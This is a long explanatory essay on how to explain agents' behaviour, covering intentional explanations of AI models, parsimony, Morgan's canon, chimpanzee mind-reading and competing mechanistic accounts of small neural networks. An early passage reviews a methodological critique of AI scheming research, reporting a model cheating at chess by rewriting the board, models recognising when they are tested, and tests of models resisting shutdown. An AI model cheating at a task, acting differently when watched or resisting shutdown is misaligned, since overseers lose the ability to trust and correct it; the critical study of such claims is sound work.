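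Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on "scheming" by AI systems was repeating these mistakes. They define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", and do not deny that AI systems might do it. But they object that researchers often relied on striking anecdotes, lacked control conditions and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also think researchers often used words such as "pretend", "know" and "willing" when the findings did not justify them.

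One study found that models could judge better than chance whether a transcript came from a test, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that being able to sort indoor from outdoor photographs does not mean a network knows whether its own computer is indoors. In another study, on whether models cheat at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence of cheating, but the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

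They suggest a control for experiments that give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts in the same way it wavers over shutdown, then its wavering over shutdown is not by itself evidence that it wants to survive.

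These models are now old, but the criticism concerns methods and applies equally to newer models. It supports preferring simpler explanations, though how far that preference is justified is a separate question. It does not rule out mentalistic explanations in general. Terrace did not show that apes have no goals, and his analysis is consistent with "Nim wanted an orange", which may be the best short explanation of those 16 signs.

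### Reasons that support an output

According to Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer, not a report of the activity that produced it. A language model can supply such reasons. It generates its explanation as a new output from a context that includes its earlier answer, and the explanation is correct if it fits the facts of the subject matter. Choi thinks people do much the same, since they do not report their neural activity either.

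This works well for checking whether an answer is right, but less well for learning how the model reached it, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

Content can still explain the output in one respect. If the model adds reliably, it answered 95 rather than 96 because 36 and 59 make 95. If the user had asked for 36 plus 60, it would have answered 96. We can know this without knowing the mechanism, as long as the model's answers are also correct in new cases.

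Choi's definition of intelligence helps to show when they will. It compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce, *N*, with the number of bits needed to describe the system, *C*:

*intelligence density = log₂ N ÷ C*

By Choi's rough figures, a table of products for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries and takes about 70,000 bits, so its density is 13.3 ÷ 70,000, or about 0.0002. The usual method of multiplication takes about 800 bits, so its density for the same products is about 0.017. The method also works for longer numbers, whereas the table has to grow. Choi says that a system knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited range of cases. The facts of the subject are then a good guide to the system's next answer.

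Few facts settle whether a line should be cut from a letter. A model could give several good justifications for cutting it, and Choi's standard of correctness would not determine which of them, if any, influenced the cut.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a model asked twice

Dennett sometimes extended the intentional stance even to a thermostat, as the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes. We can say that the thermostat switched on the furnace because it wanted the room at 22°C and believed it was colder. This correctly predicts that opening a window will turn the furnace on. The design-stance description, that the switch closes when the sensor is below 22°C, is just as short and makes the same prediction. List's argument therefore gives no reason to think that the thermostat is an agent, and Summerfield and colleagues' caution favours the plainer description. The fact that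 the room was cold does support switching on the furnace, as Choi's approach requires, but it is also simply the triggering cause.

Saying that a thermostat wants a warm room can mislead. If someone holds a candle under its sensor, the furnace stays off while the room freezes. Other evidence that the room is cold, such as ice on the windows, will not change what the thermostat does.

A chess engine is a much better candidate for having reasons. "It moved the rook because the bishop was attacking it" implies that the engine might have done something else if the bishop had been elsewhere. This kind of explanation also works for positions that have never occurred before, and no comparably short description of the code does. A programmer can also change the engine's goal without changing its information about the board. If she reverses the scores it assigns to positions, it will search for ways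 to lose, and an observer can predict its moves by ranking them in the opposite order.

The claim that the engine is trying to win can also be tested against random play. A program that picked at random from 20 legal moves would choose one of the best four 20% of the time. If the engine does so 90% of the time, the claim is justified. This doesn't show that the engine cares about winning, but an observer who says "it was trying to win" has identified what its moves depend on.

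Suppose a user asks the language model why it cut the last line, and it answers that the line would have hurt her brother. She asks again in a fresh copy of the conversation, and it answers that the line repeated an earlier point. Choi could accept both as justifications if both are true of the line. Summerfield and colleagues would advise asking many times and counting the answers before inferring a motive from any of them.

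List and Zerilli judge attributions by how well they account for what the model does. In the developer's experiments, the request for a shorter letter and the abrupt rhythm affected what the model did, but hurtfulness did not. The explanation "It was trying to shorten the letter, and treated an abrupt line as the one to lose" fits those results better than either of the model's own answers. So an intentional explanation may still be correct when the model's self-reports conflict, though the conflict shows that self-reports are a poor way to find it.

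### Telling a goal from a redescription

One can always invent a goal that fits what a system has done, just as one can say that a stone lies still because it wants to. Zerilli considers the objection that a network's only goal may be "to do [what the system does]", which adds nothing to a description of its behaviour. He concedes that the goals of simple classifiers are somewhat trivial, but argues that one still has to know a system's purpose to predict what it will do with its information.

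A goal explains more than a redescription does if it predicts what the system will do in situations that played no part in choosing the explanation. The developer could compare three accounts of the edit:

| New situation | Its goal is a shorter letter | Its goal is to spare the brother | It has a habit of cutting last lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software prevents changes to the last line | It cuts something else | It softens the line with an earlier sentence | It cuts nothing |
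| The user says that her brother enjoys being teased | It still cuts the line | It keeps the line | It still cuts the line |
| The user says that the letter is already short enough | It keeps the line | It still cuts the line | It still cuts the line |

Preventing changes to the last line tests whether the model finds another way to reach the same goal. The other two situations test whether it responds when the reasons change. They would be more informative if the user's statement were false, because an agent acts on what it takes to be true. If the letter is too long but the model leaves it alone after the user says it isn't, its edits depend on the information it has and not just on the length of the text.

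The developer should write down her predictions before running the tests. Otherwise, when a prediction fails, she can defend any goal she has attributed to the system by attributing extra beliefs to it. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that Ella did not think the gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. An attribution that needs another such belief after every failure has been refuted for practical purposes.

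A system that passes such tests has something that works like a goal, and citing that goal explains its behaviour causally. It is harder to establish whether the system also takes anything to count in favour of what it does. Hieronymi's account would require the system to settle the question of what to do, and philosophers who think this requires understanding or consciousness will not accept behavioural tests as proof. A developer who wants to know what the model will do to the next letter does not need to resolve that dispute.

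### Whether there is one agent to explain

A user can ask a model to be a kind editor in one conversation and a ruthless one in the next. If the model's apparent beliefs and goals change with each role, it may be unclear whose reasons explain the model's edits. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor. An actor may play a character who is willing to injure a rival, but this reveals little about what the actor wants or how he would behave off stage. They also question whether a system without an identity of its own can "pretend", since pretending means keeping up a false identity alongside the true one.

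List considers a similar objection, that a model which gives different users inconsistent answers has no stable beliefs. He replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text may still develop internal states that work like beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. He cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models have internal representations of places and times, and that these stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt varied. This is some evidence of stable beliefs about geography but not of stable goals, since a model could represent the position of Paris consistently while playing a different character for each user.

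People are not perfectly consistent either, and we can usually explain what they do without attributing a complete set of beliefs to them. It may be enough to attribute a goal to the model in a particular role and conversation. If a model playing a ruthless editor deletes half of a letter, its role explains this real deletion even if the ruthlessness is an act. But the explanation gives no reason to expect the model to do the same in another role.

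*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a way to find out how far a pattern in an agent's behaviour extends. It divides the sources of behaviour into two layers. The foundational layer includes the agent's architecture, memory, attention and internal representations, which determine what it can do. The modulation layer includes its role, objectives, tools, interactions with others and the rules that govern it, which affect what it does in a given setting. The paper recommends varying the prompt, role, objectives and constraints. A pattern that persists probably comes from the foundational layer, and one that shifts probably comes from the modulation layer.

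If the model cuts abrupt lines only when it is playing a ruthless editor, a new instruction may be enough to fix the problem. If it cuts them in every role, an instruction might hide the tendency without removing it.

The rule is a useful first test, but persistence can mislead. Zhang and colleagues place training on people's ratings mainly in the modulation layer, yet that training changes the model's weights, and a habit it creates may appear in every role. Researchers applying the rule would then assign the habit to the wrong layer. A pattern may also persist only because every prompt they tried had something in common. To locate the source, they would still need to compare the model before and after training or intervene on its internal activity.

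### What people want from an artificial agent

Some agents' actions are easy to explain by giving reasons. Programmers build a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent with explicit goals, conditions and plans, so a program can explain an action by citing the ones used to select it. Researchers have used such agents to study which explanations people prefer.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket home. Participants ranked five explanations, each using a different combination of four elements. One element was a valuing, which shows what the agent considers better or worse. The table gives each element's estimated effect on the odds that people would prefer an explanation containing it.

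| Element | SAM's explanation | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is fastest, and speed matters most to you | +1,002% |
| Belief | No bicycle was available, but money was | +127% |
| Desire | I wanted to let you catch the bus | +72% |
| Link between actions | You needed a ticket to take the bus | −69% |

An increase of 1,002% multiplies the odds by about 11. The favourite explanation combined valuings with beliefs and left out the desire and the link. This makes sense if people were asking why SAM chose the bus over walking or cycling, since the desire to catch the bus hardly explains that choice. The result for links is less certain, because only one explanation included a link and it was also the longest.

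Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, tested whether it helps to address the contrast directly. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was not in her office and that kitchen coffee was preferable to coffee from a shop. Explaining why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one takes only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. In 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

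Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust, out of 5, was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone). But when people compared the two kinds, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios, the full one in two, and neither clearly in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one was about why the robot had not flipped the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had that alternative in mind.

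Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

The systems in this study behaved sensibly, so more trust in them was appropriate. The study did not test whether a good explanation would make people trust a badly behaved system less, which is at least as important for safety. Its explanations were also guaranteed to be true, because they came from the plans the agents followed. A language model can easily write that speed mattered most, in the style SAM's users liked, whether or not speed influenced its choice. Before giving people this kind of answer about a language model, developers would have to test whether changing what it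 supposedly values changes what it does.

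## What parsimony is and when it is evidence

When several explanations fit what an agent did, people tend to choose the simplest, sometimes even when a more complicated one is more probable. The advice to prefer simpler explanations is called the principle of parsimony, or Ockham's razor. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, asks what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, why that should affect what we believe, and how much weight it should have. He finds it puzzling how simplicity could be a guide to truth, though he thinks it is obvious why people like simple theories.

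### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures, and point out that they may rank the same explanations differently:

- The *entity count* is the number of things that exist if the explanation is true.
- *Description length* is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation in some code.
- *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

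Suppose a machine has displayed the digits 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. One engineer thinks it is reading from a stored list of the first 10,000 digits of π. Another thinks the list is 1,000 random digits that happen to start this way. Both explanations fit the five digits displayed so far.

| Measure | 10,000 digits of π | 1,000 random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Entity count | 1 list | 1 list |
| Description length, spelling out every digit | 33,219 bits | 3,322 bits |
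| Kolmogorov complexity | Under 2,400 bits | About 3,300 bits |

The random list and π have the same entity count. The list is much shorter to write out, but a program of under 300 characters can calculate π, while almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can produce its digits.

Adding an entity can also make a theory shorter. When astronomers could not explain irregularities in the orbits of the known planets, they supposed that there was another planet, Neptune, rather than complicate the laws of motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* uses this example to show that there is typically a trade-off between having few entities and having concise principles.

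Counting entities is also harder than it sounds, because someone has to decide what counts as a single entity. For example, a pen and a guardian spirit that edits people's letters each count as one.

### Twenty choices in bits

Suppose the writer drafts 20 letters and either cuts or keeps the last line of each. Listing her choices takes 20 bits, one per letter. Her friend proposes the rule that she cuts a last line if it would hurt the reader, and this rule matches 19 of her choices.

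Suppose the rule is one of 64 equally short rules, so stating it takes 6 bits. Recovering all 20 choices also requires knowing the exception, so the total must include the bits for what the rule leaves unexplained. The number of exceptions could be anything from 0 to 20, so stating it takes log₂ 21 bits. The one exception could be any of the 20 letters, so stating its position takes log₂ 20 bits.

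*6 + log₂ 21 + log₂ 20 ≈ 6 + 4.39 + 4.32 ≈ 14.7 bits*

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the same scheme for coin tosses, giving the number of heads first and then which sequence with that many heads occurred. The rule saves about 5.3 bits. It would still save 2 bits if there were two exceptions, but with three the total would be 20.5 bits, and the plain list would be shorter. Statisticians call the general method the minimum description length principle. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) gives the quantity to minimise as

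*L(H) + L(D|H)*

where *L(H)* is the length of the hypothesis and *L(D|H)* is the length of the data when encoded with its help.

But the 6 bits depend on the friend's vocabulary. Someone with no short expression for hurting a person's feelings would have to build the idea from other words. If that takes 12 bits, the total is about 20.7, and the list is the shorter description. The two people would then disagree about whether there is a pattern worth stating, even though they agree about every letter and every exception.

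Vocabularies can differ much more than this. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to rig any programming language by adding a special rule that makes one very short program print a chosen sequence. Similarly, the friend could invent a word that means exactly these 20 choices, including the exception, and "explain" them all with that word.

### Why more data helps and 20 choices are too few

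There is a well-known mathematical reply to this problem, the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every sequence *D*,

*|K_A(D) − K_B(D)| ≤ c*

where *K_A(D)* is the length of the shortest program for *D* in language A. The proof is simple. A programmer can write an interpreter for A in B, put it in front of any program written in A, and run the result in B. So switching to B never adds more than the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, whose measures of complexity differ by at most a fixed number of bits however long the sequence is.

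The same thing happens on a small scale if the writer goes on making exceptions at the same rate:

| Letters | Exceptions | Plain list | Rule costing 6 bits | Rule costing 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 bits | 14.7 bits | 20.7 bits |
| 40 | 2 | 40 bits | 21.0 bits | 27.0 bits |
| 100 | 5 | 100 bits | 38.8 bits | 44.8 bits |

The two vocabularies always differ by 6 bits, while the amount the rule saves keeps growing. By 40 letters, both people should accept it.

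The theorem guarantees only that some constant exists, and it may be large. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrei Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree only to within hundreds of bits. That is many times the length of the list of 20 choices, so the theorem places no useful limit on how much two languages could differ on them. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives this as one reason the idealised method is impractical for small samples. Another is that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every sequence.

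People usually have to explain an agent's behaviour from a few actions, so the choice of vocabulary matters. The friend's rule would deserve more trust if she had fixed her vocabulary before reading the letters, or if the same words also helped to predict how the writer talks on the telephone, which a word invented for the 20 choices would not do.

### Whether simpler explanations are more probable

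One justification for parsimony is the claim that simpler explanations are more probable before anyone looks at the evidence. The statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed this for scientific laws in 1921. Jeffreys later gave each law a prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* increases with the order and degree of its equation and the size of its coefficients.

We can turn description lengths into probabilities in the same way, by halving the probability for every extra bit. In the friend's vocabulary, the rule with its exception is 2^5.3, or about 39, times as probable as the hypothesis that the writer followed no pattern. In the other vocabulary, the no-pattern hypothesis is about 1.6 times as probable as the rule with its exception.

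Karl Popper objected that Jeffreys's proposal breaks the laws of probability. A straight line has the form *y = a + bx* and a parabola the form *y = a + bx + cx²*. Every straight line is also a parabola in which *c* is 0, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". A defender can avoid the contradiction by requiring that *c* is not 0 in a parabola. This makes the proposal consistent, but she still needs a reason to think straight lines are more common in nature.

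A simpler claim cannot be less probable than a claim that includes it. For example, "the writer wanted to spare her brother" is at least as probable as "she wanted to spare her brother and to save paper". Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, uses "the razor of silence" for the advice to leave out the unsupported part. He contrasts it with "the razor of denial", the advice to conclude, in this case, that she did not want to save paper. Suppose it is 60% probable that she wanted to spare her brother, and that 90% of people like her with that motive also want to save paper. Then the probability that she had both motives is 54%, and the probability that she wanted only to spare him is 6%. Even if one motive is enough to explain the deletion, that does not show that the other was absent.

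### How flexible explanations lose support

A Bayesian can also favour simpler explanations without assuming that they are more probable to begin with. An explanation that allows many outcomes cannot make each of them very probable. Suppose the writer drafts three more letters, and only the first and third have hurtful endings. If she cuts hurtful lines, she will cut the first and third endings and keep the second. If she goes by her mood, all eight patterns of cutting and keeping are possible, and each might have a probability of 1/8. If she then cuts only the first and third endings, both explanations fit, but the evidence favours the first explanation by 8 to 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "precision" to describe how narrowly an explanation predicts outcomes.

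By this argument, an explanation is better the more it rules out, which is not quite the same as being simple. "She cuts hurtful lines, except at Christmas and when writing to her aunt" is more complicated than the friend's rule and no less precise. But there are a great many possible rules with two exceptions, so this one's prior probability must be small unless we already have a reason to suspect it.

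Sober examines a related preference, for one common cause over several separate ones. Suppose that two friends fall ill after lunch at the same café, and that each possible cause has a 10% chance of occurring. If spoiled soup would make them both ill, the chance of two illnesses is 10%. If each illness needed a separate cause, the chance is 10% × 10% = 1%. The evidence favours the single cause by 10 to 1. But if the café had only one spoiled portion, the soup could not have made both ill, and the evidence favours separate causes. Sober concludes that whether the simpler explanation has more support depends on empirical assumptions.

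He thinks the same is true of parsimony generally. Simplicity matters where background knowledge connects it with truth, and that connection may be quite different in another field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who called Ockham's razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". For the writer, the relevant background would be facts about how people's motives combine. An explanation with one motive gains support if she usually acts on one concern at a time, but not if her concerns usually come together.

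### Better predictions from fewer parameters

Simplicity can also help with prediction. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass through every data point, including the errors of measurement, and will then often predict new points badly. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a result about how much fit an extra parameter has to buy. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) both score a model by its fit minus a penalty, and the model with the higher score is preferable:

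*AIC score = log L − k*

*BIC score = log L − (k ÷ 2) × log n*

Here *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and the logarithms are natural. Suppose that with 100 points, log *L* is 1.5 higher for a parabola than for a straight line. AIC favours the parabola because its penalty for the extra parameter is 1, while BIC favours the line because its penalty is 2.3.

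Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster think that AIC and BIC need not conflict, because AIC is meant to find the model that will predict best and BIC the one that is most probably true. With little data, a straight line may predict better than a parabola even if the true relation is slightly curved. So even if a model with one motive predicts the writer's next edit better than a model with three, she may still have three motives.

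Results from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well rules learned from examples will work on new ones, can look like a more general defence. Suppose someone chooses a rule from a set of *N*, and it fits all *n* randomly drawn examples. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

*error rate on new cases ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n*

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 7.2% for a rule from a set of 64 and 11.3% for a rule from a set of 4,096. But the 64 rules can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that she chose the set before seeing the examples. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes this objection to "Occam's Razor", a paper by Blumer and colleagues. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) still finds a qualified justification for simplicity in guarantees of this kind, and its sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's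 razor* (2026), extends the argument to methods that give up some fit for a simpler rule. On either reading, the guarantee limits errors on similar new cases without showing that the rule describes what produced those cases.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have their own version of the razor. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, wrote that we should never attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if we can attribute it to a lower one. His dog had learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then repeated what worked, though an admiring owner might have thought that it understood latches.

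Morgan did not treat his canon as a principle of parsimony, though many psychologists now do. He warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", because he thought the simplest explanation of what an animal does is often that it thinks as we do.

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick finds four versions of the rule in use. Some behaviourists took it as a ban on explaining animal behaviour by mental states at all. Others accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data, which corresponds to Sober's razor of denial. Still others only withhold judgment on a higher explanation until they have eliminated the lower ones, which corresponds to his razor of silence. Morgan himself wavered between these two. The weakest version is a warning to students about past mistakes.

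### Whether chimpanzees read minds

In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Their article began the systematic experimental study of such questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition*. Chimpanzees might form beliefs about what others see and want, or they might only learn how others behave. In experiments that Melis and colleagues published in 2006, a person took food away when they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees chose ways of reaching that the person could not detect. The chimpanzees may have known what the person could see and hear, or they may have learned that reaching from certain places, or through certain openings, tends to work.

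Both sides have claimed that their explanation is simpler, and each is right about something different:

| What one counts | Simpler explanation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mental faculties | Behaviour reading | Everyone agrees that chimpanzees can read behaviour, so mind-reading is an extra faculty |
| Rules | Mind-reading | One faculty covers all the experiments, while behaviour reading needs a new rule for each |
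| Evolutionary changes | Mind-reading | One change in a common ancestor could explain why humans and chimpanzees behave alike |

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk relied on the first count, and Michael Tomasello and Josep Call on the second. Both counts can be measured in bits, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose mind-reading takes 12 bits to describe, plus 1 bit per experiment to state what the person could see, while the alternative needs a separate 4-bit rule about behaviour for each experiment. Mind-reading is then the longer explanation for three experiments (15 bits against 12) but the shorter one for five (17 against 20). A sceptic would dispute these figures, since a mind reader also has to learn which behaviour shows that someone is looking. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers raise a separate objection, that defenders of the rules think of each one only after seeing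 the result.

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that the evolutionary count makes humanlike mental states in chimpanzees more probable than the alternatives. Sober replies that it supports only a weaker claim, that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too. That probability could rise from 5% to 30% and still be well below one half.

Sober also shows how an experiment could make some of this counting unnecessary. Suppose that when a rival is near, a chimpanzee hides its reach from view in 60% of trials and reaches silently in 60%. If two unrelated rules produce these habits, it should do both in about 36% of trials. If a single inner state controls both, such as a belief that the rival might notice, it should do both much more often, perhaps in nearly 60%. Sober combined two of the experiments by Melis and colleagues into a design like this, so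 that the mind-reading and behaviour-reading hypotheses predict different frequencies. A chimpanzee that is alert on some trials and drowsy on others might also do both often, so a high figure would not prove that the inner state is a belief about another mind, but researchers could then test for drowsiness too.

Povinelli is less hopeful. Looking back on two decades of such research, he argues that current experiments on higher-order thinking in animals share a structural flaw and lead to circular arguments.

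### What can be said for the canon

Fitzpatrick thinks psychologists should give up all four versions. He argues that a second bias is a poor way to correct people's readiness to see human minds in animals, which is the usual reason for keeping them, since researchers can also attribute too little. For much of the twentieth century, many of them explained all animal behaviour by conditioning without good evidence. A preference for lower explanations can also discourage discoveries. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is, and throughout that time a less sophisticated explanation was available, that the bees followed the scent of returning foragers.

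He proposes a symmetrical rule, Evidentialism, under which we should accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether higher or lower.

*Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) argues that Morgan's own case for the canon is better than most philosophers have thought. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces all the useful behaviour, the higher one would have brought no advantage, so we should not expect it to have evolved. This would support even the razor of denial. But to use the argument, we must know what else the higher faculty might be good for, and one experiment with food cannot show that.

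A more modest defence appeals to how common different abilities are. Nearly all vertebrates can learn by association, as can honeybees and cuttlefish, so association is a likely explanation of what a newly studied animal does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports Irina Mikhalevich's objection that if researchers always credit association when the evidence is unclear, it will look more common than it is. The objection is weaker where separate experiments have shown that the species learns in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore suggests using the canon only where there is such evidence.

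Used like this, the canon is a sensible guide to what to test first. Herbert Terrace was right to check whether trainers were prompting his chimpanzee Nim before crediting Nim with grammar, because people were known to prompt animals without noticing. If he had found no prompting, the canon would have given him no further reason to doubt that Nim had grammar.

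## Whether parsimony can judge explanations of neural networks

Researchers can disagree about how a neural network works even though they can read every number in it, whereas nobody can look inside a chimpanzee's mind for beliefs about what others see. In 2023, two teams examined the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and described different mechanisms. Both teams had complete data, but simplicity did not settle the disagreement.

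### Two mechanisms for one network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf, including leaving them alone. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and the network's task was to output that one. Mathematicians call a system like this a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. One can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. They proposed three steps:

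1. The network looks up the matrices for the two rearrangements.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each of the 120 possible answers, it multiplies the result by the matrix that would undo that answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest for the correct answer, because undoing it puts every book back where it started.

Adding hours on a clock works the same way. Each hour is a turn of 30°, and the diagonal total for a turn of θ is 2 cos θ. Five hours plus nine hours is a turn of 420°, which leaves the hand at 60°. Turning the hand back two hours brings it to 0°, where the total is 2, while turning it back three hours brings it to −30°, where the total is 1.73. Two o'clock is the answer because it has the highest total.

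The network gives each of the 120 possible answers a score. Chughtai and colleagues found that diagonal totals from just two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in these scores. When they used only that part of the scores, the network's error on test data fell by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, they found neurons that test where a particular book ends up. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the book in place 5 to place *i*, and the second moves the book in place *j* to place 1. One of their example neurons adds a number from each:

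*(2i − 6) + (6 − 2j) = 2(i − j)*

The sum is zero exactly when *i* = *j*, which means the book from place 5 ends up in place 1. The neuron outputs zero for negative sums too, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any rearrangement. The rearrangements that take a given book to a given place form what mathematicians call a coset.

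Stander and colleagues tested this by changing the network. If the neurons check for zero, then making negative sums positive instead of setting them to zero should help, because one neuron can then do what previously took two. The change left accuracy at 100% and made the already tiny loss much smaller. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, whereas reversing only one reduced it to 0%. They argued that the matrix account does not predict the benefit from making negative sums positive, and that most of the evidence for it fits the coset account equally well.

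Neither account is clearly simpler. The matrix account has three steps and works for any group. The coset account needs a list of tests, but each test is just an addition.

### Standards for choosing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this disagreement to argue that researchers need common standards. Their framework of explanatory virtues collects properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. One is simplicity, by any of their three measures. Two others have these formulas:

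*accuracy(E) = P(data | E)*

*hv(E) = log accuracy(E) − k(E)*

Here *k* is some measure of complexity. They take the idea of a "hard to vary" explanation from the physicist David Deutsch, and count an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise *hv*. They also value fruitfulness, which is how probable an explanation makes data that nobody had when it was devised. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

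The last formula can be applied to the writer's 20 letters. With *k* in bits and logarithms to base 2, *hv* is the negative of the total description length. The friend's rule took 6 bits to state and the data took another 8.7 bits to describe, so its *hv* is −14.7. Suppose the friend adds "except when writing to her aunt", which accounts for the one exception. The data then take 4.4 bits, but if the new clause takes 7 bits, *hv* falls to −17.4, so the friend should leave the clause out.

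Someone whose vocabulary could express the clause in only 3 bits would keep it. So whether an explanation is hard to vary depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for explanations of neural networks is an open question. This gap is serious because it affects two of the three virtues they rate most highly.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

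One promising measure of simplicity is the length of a proof. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, without understanding it at all. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that a good explanation of the network should make a shorter proof possible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the idea to groups in four steps:

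1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find out by how much the idealised network favours the correct answer over the others.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

The fruit stall, where every apple and orange costs €2, gives a small example. Suppose training left the network's weights slightly off, so that it calculates

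*price = (2.01 × h₁) + (0.01 × h₂)*

and the till rounds the result to the nearest euro. As before, *h₁* is the number of apples plus the number of oranges, and *h₂* is apples minus oranges. The explanation is that the network doubles the number of pieces of fruit, so the idealised price is 2 × *h₁*. If customers can buy up to ten of each fruit, *h₁* is at most 20 and *h₂* is between −10 and 10. The real price then differs from the ideal one by at most

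*(0.01 × 20) + (0.01 × 10) = €0.30*

This is less than the €0.50 that rounding can correct, so the stall charges the right amount for all 121 possible purchases. The proof did not require running the network.

A proof can also fail when the explanation is good. If the weights were 2.02 and 0.02, the same reasoning would allow an error of €0.60, which is too large to guarantee a correct charge. The network would still charge correctly every time, because the true error would never exceed €0.40. The two worst cases cannot happen together, since *h₁* is 20 only when *h₂* is 0.

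Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, these networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The table gives average results for four of their proofs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion |
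| Use how the network's parts combine | 95.3% | 2²⁵, or about 34 million |
| Use much more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹, or about 2 million |
| The same, but bound more of the errors separately | 34.9% | 2²¹, or about 2 million |

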